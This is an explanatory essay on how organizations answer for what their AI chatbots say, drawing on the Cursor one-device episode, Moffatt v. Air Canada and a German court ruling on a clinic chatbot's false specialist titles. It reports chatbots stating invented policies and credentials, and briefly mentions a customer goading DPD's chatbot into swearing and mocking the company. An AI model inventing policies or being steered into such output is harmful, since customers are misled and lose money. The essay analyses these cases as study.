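# Editorial accountability for AI systems that speak in an organization's name

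## How organizations answer for those who speak for them

Editorial accountability is an organization's duty to explain what goes out under its name, and to correct it and accept the consequences when it is wrong. Newspapers developed much of this practice, and press offices and marketing departments have their own versions of it. Companies, public bodies and publishers now also use large language models (programs that generate text) to answer customers, post on social media and write articles. In many cases, no employee reads the text before the public does.

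In April 2025, programmers who used Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, found that it logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", which, according to eWeek, described Cursor as "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

Cursor had no such rule. Sam was a chatbot, and the rule was a hallucination, a false statement that an AI system generates and presents as fact. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) described reports of users cancelling their subscriptions and complaints about the lack of transparency. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that the email was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and apologized. eWeek reported that the company refunded the affected users and now labels the AI's support replies.

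No employee wrote the sentence telling customers about the one-device rule, and the provider, the company that built the underlying language model, had presumably never heard of the login problem. That leaves the deployer, Anysphere, which had put the chatbot to work and let it sign with a human first name. Customers attributed the email to the company, meaning they took it as the company's own word, and by apologizing, Truell acted as if they were right to. A statement that nobody meant to make is odd, but organizations have already settled on a few ways of dealing with errors by the people who speak for them.

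### Spokespeople, brand accounts and publishers

An organization appoints a spokesperson to present agreed positions on certain subjects and keep quiet about others. Most of the checking happens beforehand, when managers and lawyers decide what the spokesperson should say. After that, the organization relies on the spokesperson's judgment, including about when to stop and promise an answer later.

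Public relations codes make practitioners responsible for checking what they release. The Public Relations Society of America's *Ethics for an Evolving Profession* requires members to investigate the accuracy of what they release on a client's behalf and promptly correct errors for which they are responsible. One of its examples of misconduct is a member who finds wrong information on a website or in a media kit and leaves it there. In Britain, the Chartered Institute of Public Relations' code of conduct, *Appendix A*, lists checking reliability and accuracy "before dissemination" as good practice. Its members must also ensure that subordinates and subcontractors follow the code, and should delegate work only to people with the skill to do it. They must never deliberately hide that they represent someone. The drafters had in mind a lobbyist who poses as a concerned citizen, and the wording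 only loosely fits a chatbot that passes for a person.

An organization answers to outsiders for what its spokesperson says. If it has led others to believe that this person may speak for it, even a promise the spokesperson was not authorized to make may bind it (lawyers call this apparent authority). The spokesperson answers to the employer and, more weakly, to the profession. CIPR has a panel that considers complaints against members. PRSA has dropped its emphasis on enforcement, and its board can only bar or expel people whom a government agency has sanctioned or a court has convicted over conduct that breaks the code, so PRSA itself is unlikely to punish a member for a careless press release.

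Companies control brand accounts more loosely. Staff post in the company's voice, usually without their own names, and in practice anyone with the login can do so. A manager may approve planned campaigns, but for quick posts and replies the company relies on having chosen sensible people and trained them.

During the presidential debate on October 3, 2012, Barack Obama mentioned his grandmother, who had died shortly before he won the 2008 election. Someone then posted a joke on the official Twitter account of the appliance maker KitchenAid, saying that she had known how bad things were going to be and had died three days before he became president. The Los Angeles Times' *KitchenAid tweet about Obama stirs critics' anger* (2012) attributes the post to a member of the company's social media team and describes threats of a boycott. Cynthia Soledad, a senior marketing director, said in a statement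 carried by the public radio station WFIT (2012) that the employee had meant to use a personal account.

KitchenAid soon deleted the post, and Soledad apologized to Obama, his family and "everyone on Twitter". The company called the tweet "in no way a representation of the brand's opinion". Soledad wrote that the tweet's author would no longer be tweeting for KitchenAid. NBC News' *KitchenAid apologizes for dead grandma Obama debate Tweet* quotes Soledad as adding, "That said, I take full responsibility for my team."

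An organization can consistently disown an opinion and take responsibility for it. KitchenAid had not authorized the joke, and its author had not meant to speak for the company. But followers could see only the account, and KitchenAid had decided who could post from it. The Week's *KitchenAid jokes about Obama's deceased grandmother* quotes David Griner of the trade magazine Adweek, who expected a bad day for the employee and also for the "somebodies that gave said employee the keys". A customer service chatbot is more like a brand account than a spokesperson. It uses the company's voice, and the important decision is whether to give it access. However, Soledad could take the joke's author off the account and expect the rest of the team to learn from it. Anysphere could switch Sam off or change its instructions, but it had no author to discipline.

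In publishing, reporters and outside contributors write, editors choose and check what appears, and the publication corrects errors. Editorial responsibility means deciding what to publish and then answering for it. *The Code in full*, from the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, contains the rules for most of the British press, and the present version has been in force since January 2025. Editors and publishers must apply the rules to all editorial material, in print and online, and must take care that contributors who are not journalists observe them too. Publishers accept the code by contract with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the regulator, so it has more force than a public relations code. A publication that loses a case before IPSO must print the ruling in full.

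The code's accuracy clause imposes two duties. Before publication, the press must "take care" not to print inaccurate or misleading material, though a careful newspaper can meet this duty and still be wrong. Afterwards, it must correct any significant inaccuracy promptly and with due prominence, however careful it was. Steigenberger's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* sets out IPSO's view that the code covers all published content, whatever tools went into it, and that responsibility "always rests with the publisher". The duty to correct applies to AI-written text with little difficulty. It is harder to say what taking care means when a machine writes the text, and the answer depends on how the machine writes it.

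### How a chatbot composes a reply

A language model writes in small steps. Its units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one of them, with the likelier tokens more likely to come up, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. If *c* stands for the context, meaning everything the model receives before it starts, then the probability of a whole reply is

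P(reply | *c*) = P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *c*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are its tokens. Nothing in this formula stands for truth. Training does make true continuations more probable, often very much more, because much of the text that models learn from is accurate and developers reward correct answers. But a false sentence that sounds right can score well too.

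Suppose the model writing the Cursor email has got as far as "Cursor is designed to work with", and gives "multiple" a probability of 70% and "one" 20% (the numbers are invented). One time in five, it will pick "one". The words that follow will then probably fit a one-device limit, including a plausible reason for it, such as security. Another customer with the same question may get the opposite answer. eWeek quotes Marcus Merrell of Sauce Labs, a software testing firm, who named two faults in Cursor's bot: hallucination and these "non-deterministic results". Developers can set the software to always pick the most likely token, which removes most of the variation, but if that token is wrong, everyone gets the same wrong answer.

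The deployer influences all this through the context, which usually starts with a system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message, such as to be polite, discuss only billing and accounts, and never promise a refund. These instructions usually shift the probabilities by a lot, but they do not guarantee that the model will comply. Many companies also add retrieval, in which software splits the company's help pages and policies into passages, finds the ones that best match the customer's question, and adds them to the context for the model to use.

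Retrieval helps a good deal, but a system can still give wrong answers when its documents are correct. The search may return the page for another product, or a rule without the exception two paragraphs further down. Even with the right passage, the model may merge two rules or drop a condition. Companies also seldom write down that they don't have a particular rule, and better documents rarely fill this gap. If a customer asks why the program keeps logging them out, and the cause is a fault that nobody has written up yet, the search finds nothing useful. The model still composes a reply based on how software companies generally write about such problems, and it may cite a device limit because many of them have one. Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, told Goldman that without the right constraints AI will "confidently" fill in gaps. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026)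 similarly describes invented answers that sound like policy. Developers can have a second model compare each draft with the retrieved passages, or pass the customer to a person when the search finds nothing. Both measures reduce errors without eliminating them.

### Liability and accountability

So a company can send out a falsehood although nobody lied and every document was in order. Whether it then owes anything depends on whether we mean liability or accountability. Liability is a legal duty to pay, stop or put things right, and it varies with the country, the type of statement and the harm. Accountability is the wider duty to explain, correct and accept consequences for what was said, whether or not a court would enforce it. Truell and Soledad both apologized without a court order. Some companies, by contrast, pay to settle a claim and never explain what went wrong. Public relations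 codes deal almost entirely with accountability. The Editors' Code falls somewhere between the two, because publishers have signed a contract to obey it.

PRSA's ethics board holds that when a machine makes a mistake, the people with oversight at the time are accountable, even if those who created the algorithms have long since moved on or are hard to identify. The board reasons that people take care partly because they fear losing a job, a good name or a lawsuit. A machine has none of these fears, so someone who does have them must answer for the result. That person need not have caused the error, but the board expects them to find the cause, make sure someone fixes it, and be open about both.

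That is sensible, but it works only if the person with oversight had some power to prevent the mistake. A support manager might inherit a chatbot that another department bought, with instructions nobody will let them change. The company could conveniently name that manager in an apology, but the manager could have done little to prevent the mistake. For PRSA's advice that companies draw "clear lines of human responsibility" to work, the responsible person would need the authority to change the system or turn it off.

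### What is different about AI

The most obvious change is volume. If a chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day and one in 200 contains a false statement, it sends 50 false replies daily. Reading every reply before it goes out, at two minutes each, would take about 333 hours, or some 42 people working eight-hour days, and the company could have those people write the replies instead. A reviewer who read a random 200 would find, on average, one of the 50.

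An AI system also writes a new text for each reader. When a newspaper prints an error, every reader sees the same error, and one complaint can lead to a correction for all. KitchenAid's tweet was public too, and strangers pointed out the problem within minutes. Sam's answer went to a private inbox and became public because a user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. To correct such an error properly, a company would have to search its records for everyone who received it in any wording. Even the press finds it awkward to place corrections online. IPSO's *Due Prominence in Digital Media* points out that many publications have no established corrections page on the web.

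KitchenAid could trace its tweet to one member of staff by the next day, but an inquiry into a chatbot's sentence may find only contributors, none of whom wrote it. One person wrote the system prompt, others wrote the help pages, the provider trained the model, and a manager approved the purchase. Each may have done a decent job.

Finally, users can steer a chatbot's output. A customer can ask leading questions, tell the chatbot to play a part, or type instructions that contradict the system prompt, and some of the resulting words are then partly the customer's doing. Reporters try similar tactics on spokespeople, who learn to notice them, but KitchenAid's followers had no way to make its account post anything. The case for attributing a chatbot's words to the organization is therefore weaker in some exchanges, though hardly in Cursor's, where a paying customer asked an ordinary question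 about logging in.

Public relations advice has only begun to deal with this, and it is not consistent. Tsipursky (2026), in *AI Guardrails That Protect Trust Without Slowing Communications*, wants every review to name the person who checks, the source to check against and the questions to answer before release, and lists "publishing without human review" as a prohibited use. That is good practice for a press release or an executive's article, but applied literally to customer service, it would rule out Sam and every chatbot like it. Bagdade and Skogrand (2026), in *AI Can Act. Communicators Are Still Accountable*, discuss PRSA's newest advisory, which covers AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email without approval of each step. They want organizations to establish where a person must approve before an agent speaks, which implies that an agent may sometimes speak without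 approval.

Pre-approval means that a named person approves each text before release, as is still required in finance for some communications. Pre-publication control is broader and includes anything an organization does in advance to govern what is said in its name, such as limiting a chatbot to certain topics or testing it on a few hundred awkward questions before launch.

Pre-approval can fail at low volume too. Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, describes a small tour operator whose blog recommended the "Weldborough Hot Springs" in Tasmania, which do not exist. A nearby hotel was soon getting about five calls a day about them, and two or three visitors in person. The operator had outsourced its marketing material to another firm. The operator's owner, Scott Hennessey, said he normally reviewed each post himself, but this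 one went online while he was out of the country. Evidently the arrangement allowed posts to go online before he had read them.

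## Air Canada's chatbot and the refund it described

Jake Moffatt followed the advice of Air Canada's chatbot and paid several hundred dollars too much for two flights. Moffatt asked the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, to order a refund. Christopher Rivers's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is nine pages long and concerns less than a thousand dollars, but in a commentary with the same title, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) called it a milestone.

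### The 90-day answer

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounted for people traveling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer. According to the chatbot, customers who needed to leave at once, or had "already travelled", could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

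The chatbot gave Moffatt the wrong rule, but its answer included a link to the right one. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel was complete.

Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day, and an employee said the discounted fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). Nobody produced evidence that the two had discussed applying for the discount afterwards. Moffatt then booked the flight out for $794.98 and, on November 16, the flight home for $845.38. Moffatt requested the refund on November 17, a day before the flight home, and Rivers does not discuss whether the request met the airline's own rule for that flight.

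Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. On February 5, 2023, Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 goodwill coupon but refused to pay the refund. Admitting the mistake and planning to correct it were a good part of accountability, but the airline would not cover what the mistake had cost Moffatt, who had to establish liability to recover the money.

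### Five things to prove

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Rivers supplied one, finding that a customer who complains of having relied on a chatbot is in substance alleging negligent misrepresentation. This is a civil wrong in which someone carelessly gives false information and another person loses by trusting it. Following a 1993 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada, Moffatt had to show, as more likely than not, that

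1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care,
2. its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading,
3. it made the statement negligently,
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and
5. this reliance caused a loss.

Rivers had little difficulty finding that the airline owed a duty of care and that the chatbot's answer was false. In Rivers's view, an airline must take reasonable care over what it tells customers because it sells them a service. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own webpage, and the airline's representative had called it misleading.

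The decision is weakest on negligence. Rivers found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", but the airline had given the tribunal no information about what sort of chatbot it was, who tested it or how often it made mistakes. Rivers then addressed Air Canada's argument that Moffatt could find the correct rule elsewhere on the site, replying that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. That is a good reason to think Moffatt was sensible to trust the chatbot, but it has little bearing on whether the airline was careless in running it.

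In practice, Rivers inferred carelessness from a wrong answer and the airline's silence about how it had set up the chatbot. This seems fair for a small claim, since only the airline had that information and it could have provided it. But a company that presented test results and a record of prompt corrections might persuade another tribunal that it had taken reasonable care, even if its chatbot had given the same answer, and the customer would then bear the loss. Not every legal claim requires proof of fault. A German court, for example, has attributed a clinic chatbot's false statements to the clinic without it.

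On reliance, Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should know that one section of the website was accurate and another was not. The chatbot's answer linked to the correct rule, but people follow a link like that when they want more detail, and the answer already gave a deadline and named a form. Moffatt was also booking a flight for the next day after a death in the family.

The reliance requirement also rules out claims by some users who steer a chatbot into saying what they want. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, describes a frustrated customer of the delivery company DPD who persuaded its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how terrible the company was. The poem embarrassed DPD, but the customer could hardly claim to have been misled by it. Someone who talks a chatbot into promising a free flight would also struggle to show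 that they were misled, and a tribunal could reject the claim without a special rule about AI.

Moffatt told the tribunal that they would not have paid full price for a last-minute flight. Rivers accepted this because Moffatt had asked about the discount first and then diligently pursued the refund.

### The award

Damages for misrepresentation should put people where they would have been without the false statement. Rivers compared what Moffatt had paid with what the tickets were worth, and took the $380 from the telephone call as the value of each fare before taxes and charges. Air Canada knew its own bereavement fares but had offered no other figure, so Rivers assumed that evidence of those fares would not have helped the airline. Moffatt had claimed $880, but this left out the taxes and airport charges he would also have paid on discounted tickets. With those included, the damages came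 to $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total order to $812.02.

Like the chatbot's answer, the decision contains mistakes, although a person wrote and signed it. Two arithmetic errors each reduced Moffatt's damages by $10. For the outbound flight, the discounted fare of $380, charges of $62.12 and tax of $22.11 add up to $464.23, but the decision gives $474.23. It also gives the total Moffatt paid as $1,630.36, but the two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36. Without these errors, the damages would have been $670.88.

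The award is what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's answer had been true, which is normally the remedy for a broken promise. Compensating him for being misled would probably have led to the same amount, because a customer who knew the real rule could have asked for the cheaper fare before flying. The amounts would differ if a chatbot described a discount that the airline did not offer to anyone.

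### Paragraph 27

The best-known passage of the decision addresses Air Canada's argument that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Air Canada did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission".

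Later accounts tend to drop the "in effect". PYMNTS, for instance, reports that the airline said the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision attributes no such statement to the airline. Rivers was interpreting an argument the airline gave no reasons for. His reading is natural, but like some other readers, I suspect the airline meant something more mundane.

Agents, servants and representatives include people, so read literally, the airline was also disclaiming liability for its call centre staff. It could hardly do business on those terms. The phrase sounds like the standard wording companies use to limit their liability for what employees and contractors do. Air Canada was also relying on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, and the employee who represented the airline may have borrowed the phrase from there. If so, Air Canada was clumsily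 invoking its standard terms and had no theory about the legal status of chatbots.

Rivers answered that a chatbot, though interactive, "is still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether it "comes from a static page or a chatbot". This reasoning treats the chatbot more like a publication than a spokesperson, so nobody has to decide whether software can be an agent or how much authority it had. It works well for attribution because Moffatt saw one website, and Air Canada had decided what to put on it, much as KitchenAid had decided who could post from its account.

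The comparison with a static page is less helpful on the question of care. An employee can proofread a page once, and it stays the same until somebody edits it. A language model writes each answer anew, so nobody can proofread its answers in advance.

Air Canada's chatbot may have picked from answers that staff had written in advance, as many customer service chatbots did when Moffatt used it, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 90-day answer, with its link and emphasized text, reads like a prewritten answer. Fisher lists the case among the consequences of AI hallucinations, as does Amiram Shachar in Goldman's article, but the answer could equally have been an outdated paragraph that nobody deleted. Sookman describes the ruling as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools, and the step was even smaller if the chatbot was scripted.

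### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is "not a court decision" but considers it a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Steve Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases to follow. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* predicted that the rules on AI and corporate liability "probably won't be written in small claims court". The article quotes Sookman, who wondered whether the airline would have done better to settle and added that nobody knew whether it had tried.

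Future defendants will probably look most closely at the tariff. Air Canada told the tribunal what its tariff supposedly said but did not provide a copy, and Rivers held that a "sophisticated litigant" should know better. The contract defense failed for that reason, and the tribunal never considered whether such terms could protect a company from its chatbot's mistakes.

Kelvin Low (2024), replying to Hedley, asked whether the missing terms were an entire agreement clause, which states that the written contract contains everything the parties agreed. Such a clause can make it harder to rely on anything said beforehand. Low also asked whether it would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada, which the decision does not resolve. A company might instead put a warning next to the chat window and argue that no reasonable customer would trust the answers. That argument would be awkward to make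 about a service meant to answer customers' questions.

### Cursor's customers and the one-device rule

Air Canada's chatbot offered Moffatt a refund that the airline did not want to give, while Cursor's chatbot, Sam, invented a restriction. The New York Times, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, reported that Sam had told several customers about the supposed change.

One customer who cancelled, quoted by Fisher, ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions. About three hours after the first post on Reddit, the company replied that users were free to work on multiple machines. It had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. eWeek reported that it had. Sam's explanation was therefore wrong about the policy but fairly close about the cause, which did involve security. An employee who had heard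 about the security update might well have read the email and approved it.

Most of these customers would have had a weak claim for negligent misrepresentation because they had little loss to recover. They were paying for a service, the statement was false, and they had good reason to believe an email from the company's support address about its own rules. But customers who cancelled also stopped paying, and Cursor refunded the affected users. Someone who had bought a second subscription for a second computer would have had the clearest loss. Cursor may easily have lost more in cancelled subscriptions than the $812.02 that Air Canada had to pay.

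Publicity also greatly affected how quickly each company acted. Moffatt complained privately, with a screenshot, and waited until February 2024 for an order, while Cursor's users complained in public and got a correction the same day. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) describes a similar experience at BMW Toronto. The dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", offered a customer $27,162.79 for his 2021 BMW X3, exactly the amount he still owed on it, and booked an appointment to complete the deal. An employee later called to withdraw the offer.

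The dealership reinstated it only after CBC News got in touch. Its sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, said the chatbot had mistaken the debt for the purchase price after a miscommunication by an employee. The Drive quotes the customer, Giacomelli, as saying that companies that replace employees with AI "need to be honoring what that AI says".

### Labelling Sam

Goldman quotes Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's former chief decision scientist, who complained that users "hate being tricked by a machine posing as a human". The labels Cursor then added to its AI replies address this complaint, and European Union law now makes it a separate duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

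A label is most useful to customers who can then reach a person. In *Cursor Support Email Replies*, an undated thread on the company's forum, customers call Sam a bot, so they knew they were not dealing with a person. One wrote that Sam had promised to connect them with a human, but that they then heard nothing. Another said that Sam had issued a refund too early, when they had wanted a person to review the request first. Staff stepped in after customers posted in the thread. In *Are the email addresses published by Cursor not manually processed?*, someone advises a customer to ask explicitly for human review and warns that it may take a few replies.

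Moffatt's case gives little support to the defense that customers should be more careful about believing an answer when a label tells them it comes from an AI. Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, and Rivers still found it reasonable to rely on the answer.

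## A German clinic's chatbot and the false specialist titles

Aesthetify, a company in the German town of Recklinghausen, sells Botox, hyaluronic acid and laser treatments. Its managing directors are two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. They star in a reality show called The Beauty Docs, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In spring 2025, the chatbot on the company's website credited both with a medical qualification that neither has.

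A consumer association sued, and on May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claim. Unlike Jake Moffatt, the association did not have to show that anyone had relied on the chatbot or lost money. The judges could therefore concentrate on why a company should be responsible for words that none of its staff chose, a question the Canadian tribunal had settled in a few sentences.

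### Three questions, three titles

In Germany, a *Facharzt*, or specialist, is a doctor who has completed recognized further training in a field and passed an examination. The association based its case on three questions put to the chatbot on April 3, 2025. When asked whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes and added that they had the necessary expertise and experience. When asked which specialist title they held, it said both were specialists in aesthetic medicine. When asked simply whether they were specialists, it said they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. Every answer ended with the offer of an appointment.

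Only the first of the three titles exists, and Rick and Nick do not hold it. Aesthetify's chatbot was probably not scripted, because its answers varied.

According to Aesthetify, an outside firm had built the chatbot and given it only the company's own website texts and frequently asked questions. Both sides agreed that this material contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. The website had never described either director as a specialist, but it had advertised other doctors at the company, some of whom had since left, as specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. The judgment does not explain how the chatbot arrived at its answers, but it could plausibly have mixed up the doctors. A search for "specialist" would find the passage about the employees, and the model could then attach the title to the two doctors in the question. The website presumably did not state that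 Rick and Nick were *not* specialists, since few clinics would advertise that.

On April 10, the association sent a warning letter. It asked for €260 in costs and a signed undertaking not to repeat the claims, with a penalty for any breach. Aesthetify had the chatbot switched off at once. It then had two safeguards added: an instruction in the prompt to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt*, and a filter that suppressed the word in the chatbot's replies. On April 23, the company admitted that the answers were wrong and blamed a regrettable technical oversight. But it did not sign the undertaking or pay the €260.

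This was a decent response in terms of accountability, and much faster than Air Canada's, but it did not end the dispute. German law presumes that a company that has broken the competition rules once may do so again. Repairing the chatbot did not remove that presumption, which usually requires an undertaking backed by a penalty. The two sides were also old opponents. BRANDI's *Vorher-Nachher-Bilder bei medizinischen Beauty-Eingriffen unzulässig* (2025), a press release from the association's lawyers, announced that the association had beaten Aesthetify at the Federal Court of Justice over before-and-after pictures of noses and chins.

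### Why the answers counted as the clinic's own

Germany's Unfair Competition Act prohibits misleading commercial acts that could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. False statements about a business's qualifications are one example. A commercial act must be someone's "conduct" and be directly connected with selling goods or services. The chatbot kept offering appointments, which made the connection easy to establish, so the parties argued mainly about conduct.

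Aesthetify first argued that the chatbot had produced the false titles autonomously, without any human decision behind them. It said that the chatbot calculated probabilities within a set framework, and that nobody directed or checked individual answers. The company added that nobody could tell whether a particular answer came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these.

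The judges were willing to assume that the chatbot did work this way, but they found the human decision earlier, when Aesthetify and its contractor chose to put a chatbot configured this way on the website. In the court's view, the chatbot was only a technical means of talking to potential patients, and Aesthetify was responsible for running it and had a decisive influence on how it communicated. Härting, a law firm that analyzed the judgment, identifies the same two elements, responsibility and sufficient influence, as decisive.

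The main precedent was a 2021 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice about a contract generator, a program that asks users questions and assembles a legal document from their answers. The federal judges treated the documents as the work of the company behind the program, although no employee touched them. The Hamm judges acknowledged that people had written the generator's building blocks in advance, while Aesthetify's chatbot may have formed its own sentences. They thought this difference did not matter, because both programs handled each request without human involvement and the chatbot also drew on material that Aesthetify had supplied.

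The comparison with a contract generator is convincing on attribution, since in both cases a company chose to let software deal with its customers. It is weaker on how well a company can prevent errors, because a lawyer can proofread a contract generator's clauses before launch. The court did not need to resolve this, because its main reasoning did not depend on whether Aesthetify had been careful.

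The judges reasoned that Aesthetify had control over the chatbot's answers because it had easily stopped the chatbot from giving its directors a specialist title. This answers the strong form of the autonomy defense. However, a company that can suppress an error once someone has reported it may still be unable to predict the next one. The filter is also crude because it catches only one word. On its own, it would not stop the chatbot from calling Rick an "experienced plastic surgeon", and it would suppress a true statement about an employee who really is a specialist.

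Companies might also worry that a court will use their repairs against them. But leaving this chatbot alone would have been worse, because it would have kept making false claims. Aesthetify also had influence over the chatbot before the repair, since it had decided what the chatbot was for and what material it used.

### Third parties and contractors

The company next argued that it had not breached any duty to check. German courts have long limited what they expect of businesses whose services others use to break the law. An online marketplace, for example, is not liable for every unlawful offer by a seller, but it must take possible and reasonable steps to guard against such offers. Aesthetify wanted the same treatment, arguing that a sensible business in its position would have had no reason to expect these particular errors before the association complained.

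The court replied that those rules concern infringements by third parties, and that a chatbot is not a third party, so Aesthetify had committed the infringement itself. The company also cited a 2013 judgment about Google's autocomplete function, in which the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine is liable for defamatory suggestions only if it breaches a duty to check. The Hamm court said that this kind of liability, for contributing to an interference with someone's rights, no longer applies in unfair competition law. It still applies in other areas of law, and Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* describes how a court in Aachen used it against Google in September 2026, after Google had refused to remove a false AI answer about a doctor.

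Aesthetify also said that it had not built the chatbot. The association did not accept the company's account of who had developed it and on what material, but the court did not have to settle this, because the Unfair Competition Act makes a business liable for infringements by those it engages, including IT contractors. Aesthetify might be able to recover its costs from the developer, depending on their contract, but that would be a separate dispute. Correct source material did not excuse the company either. Eckert (2026) concludes in *Liability for AI* that whoever puts a chatbot on a website bears the risk that it hallucinates.

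The Hamm court called the chatbot a technical means and so, like the Canadian tribunal before it, avoided the question of whether software can be an agent. The cases differ on fault. Moffatt had to prove negligence, at least formally, while the association only had to prove that the answers were misleading and attributable to Aesthetify. DLA Piper sees a possible trend towards courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their chatbots tell customers. That describes the German judgment well when the remedy is an order to stop.

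A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A company like Aesthetify could still argue in California that nobody could have expected the error, an argument the Hamm court also considered.

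### The question the clinic should have expected

The judges also held that even if Aesthetify owed only a duty of care, it had breached that duty. The care required depends on how serious the danger is, how important the interests at stake are, and how much effort prevention would take.

The court thought the question about specialist titles was an obvious one to ask. People considering a cosmetic procedure have good reason to ask about a doctor's training, especially after years of media coverage of botched treatments. Aesthetify had advertised the titles of its employed doctors, which showed it knew that customers cared. In its first response to the lawsuit, the company denied advertising them, and it conceded the point only about a week before the hearing. The court also applied stricter standards because the case involved health.

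A careful business would therefore have expected customers to ask the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists, and would have realized that it might invent an answer. The judges counted the repair against Aesthetify a second time, reasoning that since it was easy to make in April 2025, the company could reasonably have made it before the chatbot went online.

This involves some hindsight, since a particular false statement is easy to prevent once someone has sent you a copy of it. Härting considers it practically impossible to foresee every answer when setting up an AI assistant, and advises companies to react quickly when they learn of an error. But the court asked Aesthetify only to foresee a question that many patients would want to ask, about its two best-known doctors, in a field where the law regulates titles. A clinic could draw up a list of such questions in an afternoon, covering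 qualifications, prices, risks and likely results.

Asking each question once would not be enough, because a language model's answers vary. If a chatbot gives a false answer with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one false answer in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For an error that occurs one time in 20, testers would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of catching it. For one that occurs one time in 200, they would have to ask 598 times. A company can automate the questions, but someone still has to decide which answers are false. Aesthetify's error would have been much easier to find, because all three answers in the case were wrong. A single employee would probably have noticed it within a few minutes.

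This part of the judgment comes close to making testing before launch a legal expectation, at least for foreseeable questions on sensitive subjects. But it is only the court's alternative reasoning. Under the main reasoning, the court would have ordered Aesthetify to stop even if the company had a thorough record of tests.

Such a record could matter later. Under the order, each breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of the managing directors, but only if the breach is culpable. If the chatbot calls Rick a specialist again, Aesthetify could argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution. Damages under German unfair competition law likewise require intent or negligence. A company may therefore have to stop making a claim even if it was careful, but its care still affects what it has to pay.

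Eckert recommends combining topic filters and other technical limits with continuous monitoring, spot checks and handing difficult cases to a person. For Switzerland, Eckert expects courts to reach a similar result and says companies that use AI must select the system carefully, organize its use properly and supervise it. Neither the recommendations nor these duties require a person to approve each reply. Employers must take much the same care with staff, and KitchenAid's problem in 2012 was arguably one of supervision.

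### Leading questions and a possible appeal

The court left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question. It found that the questions to Aesthetify's chatbot were neither slanted nor suggestive. That is clearly right for the third question, which asked only whether Rick and Nick were specialists. The second asked which title they held and so assumed they had one, but the chatbot had just said that they did.

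In a 2025 copyright case, a Munich court had already held the operators of a language model responsible for infringing outputs because they controlled what happened. It accepted that control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but not when the prompt is simple. A similar rule would not have changed the outcome for Aesthetify, whose chatbot made its errors in response to ordinary questions.

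The Hamm court heard the case first because German law sends this type of consumer action straight to a higher regional court. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) says they did so because attributing a chatbot's false information raises new legal questions, and lists the judgment as not final in June 2026. DLA Piper wrote the same month that the case "remains on appeal", whereas CMS and Eckert mention only the permission to appeal. The association can enforce the order in the meantime if it provides security, which the court set at €10,000 for each of the three prohibited titles.

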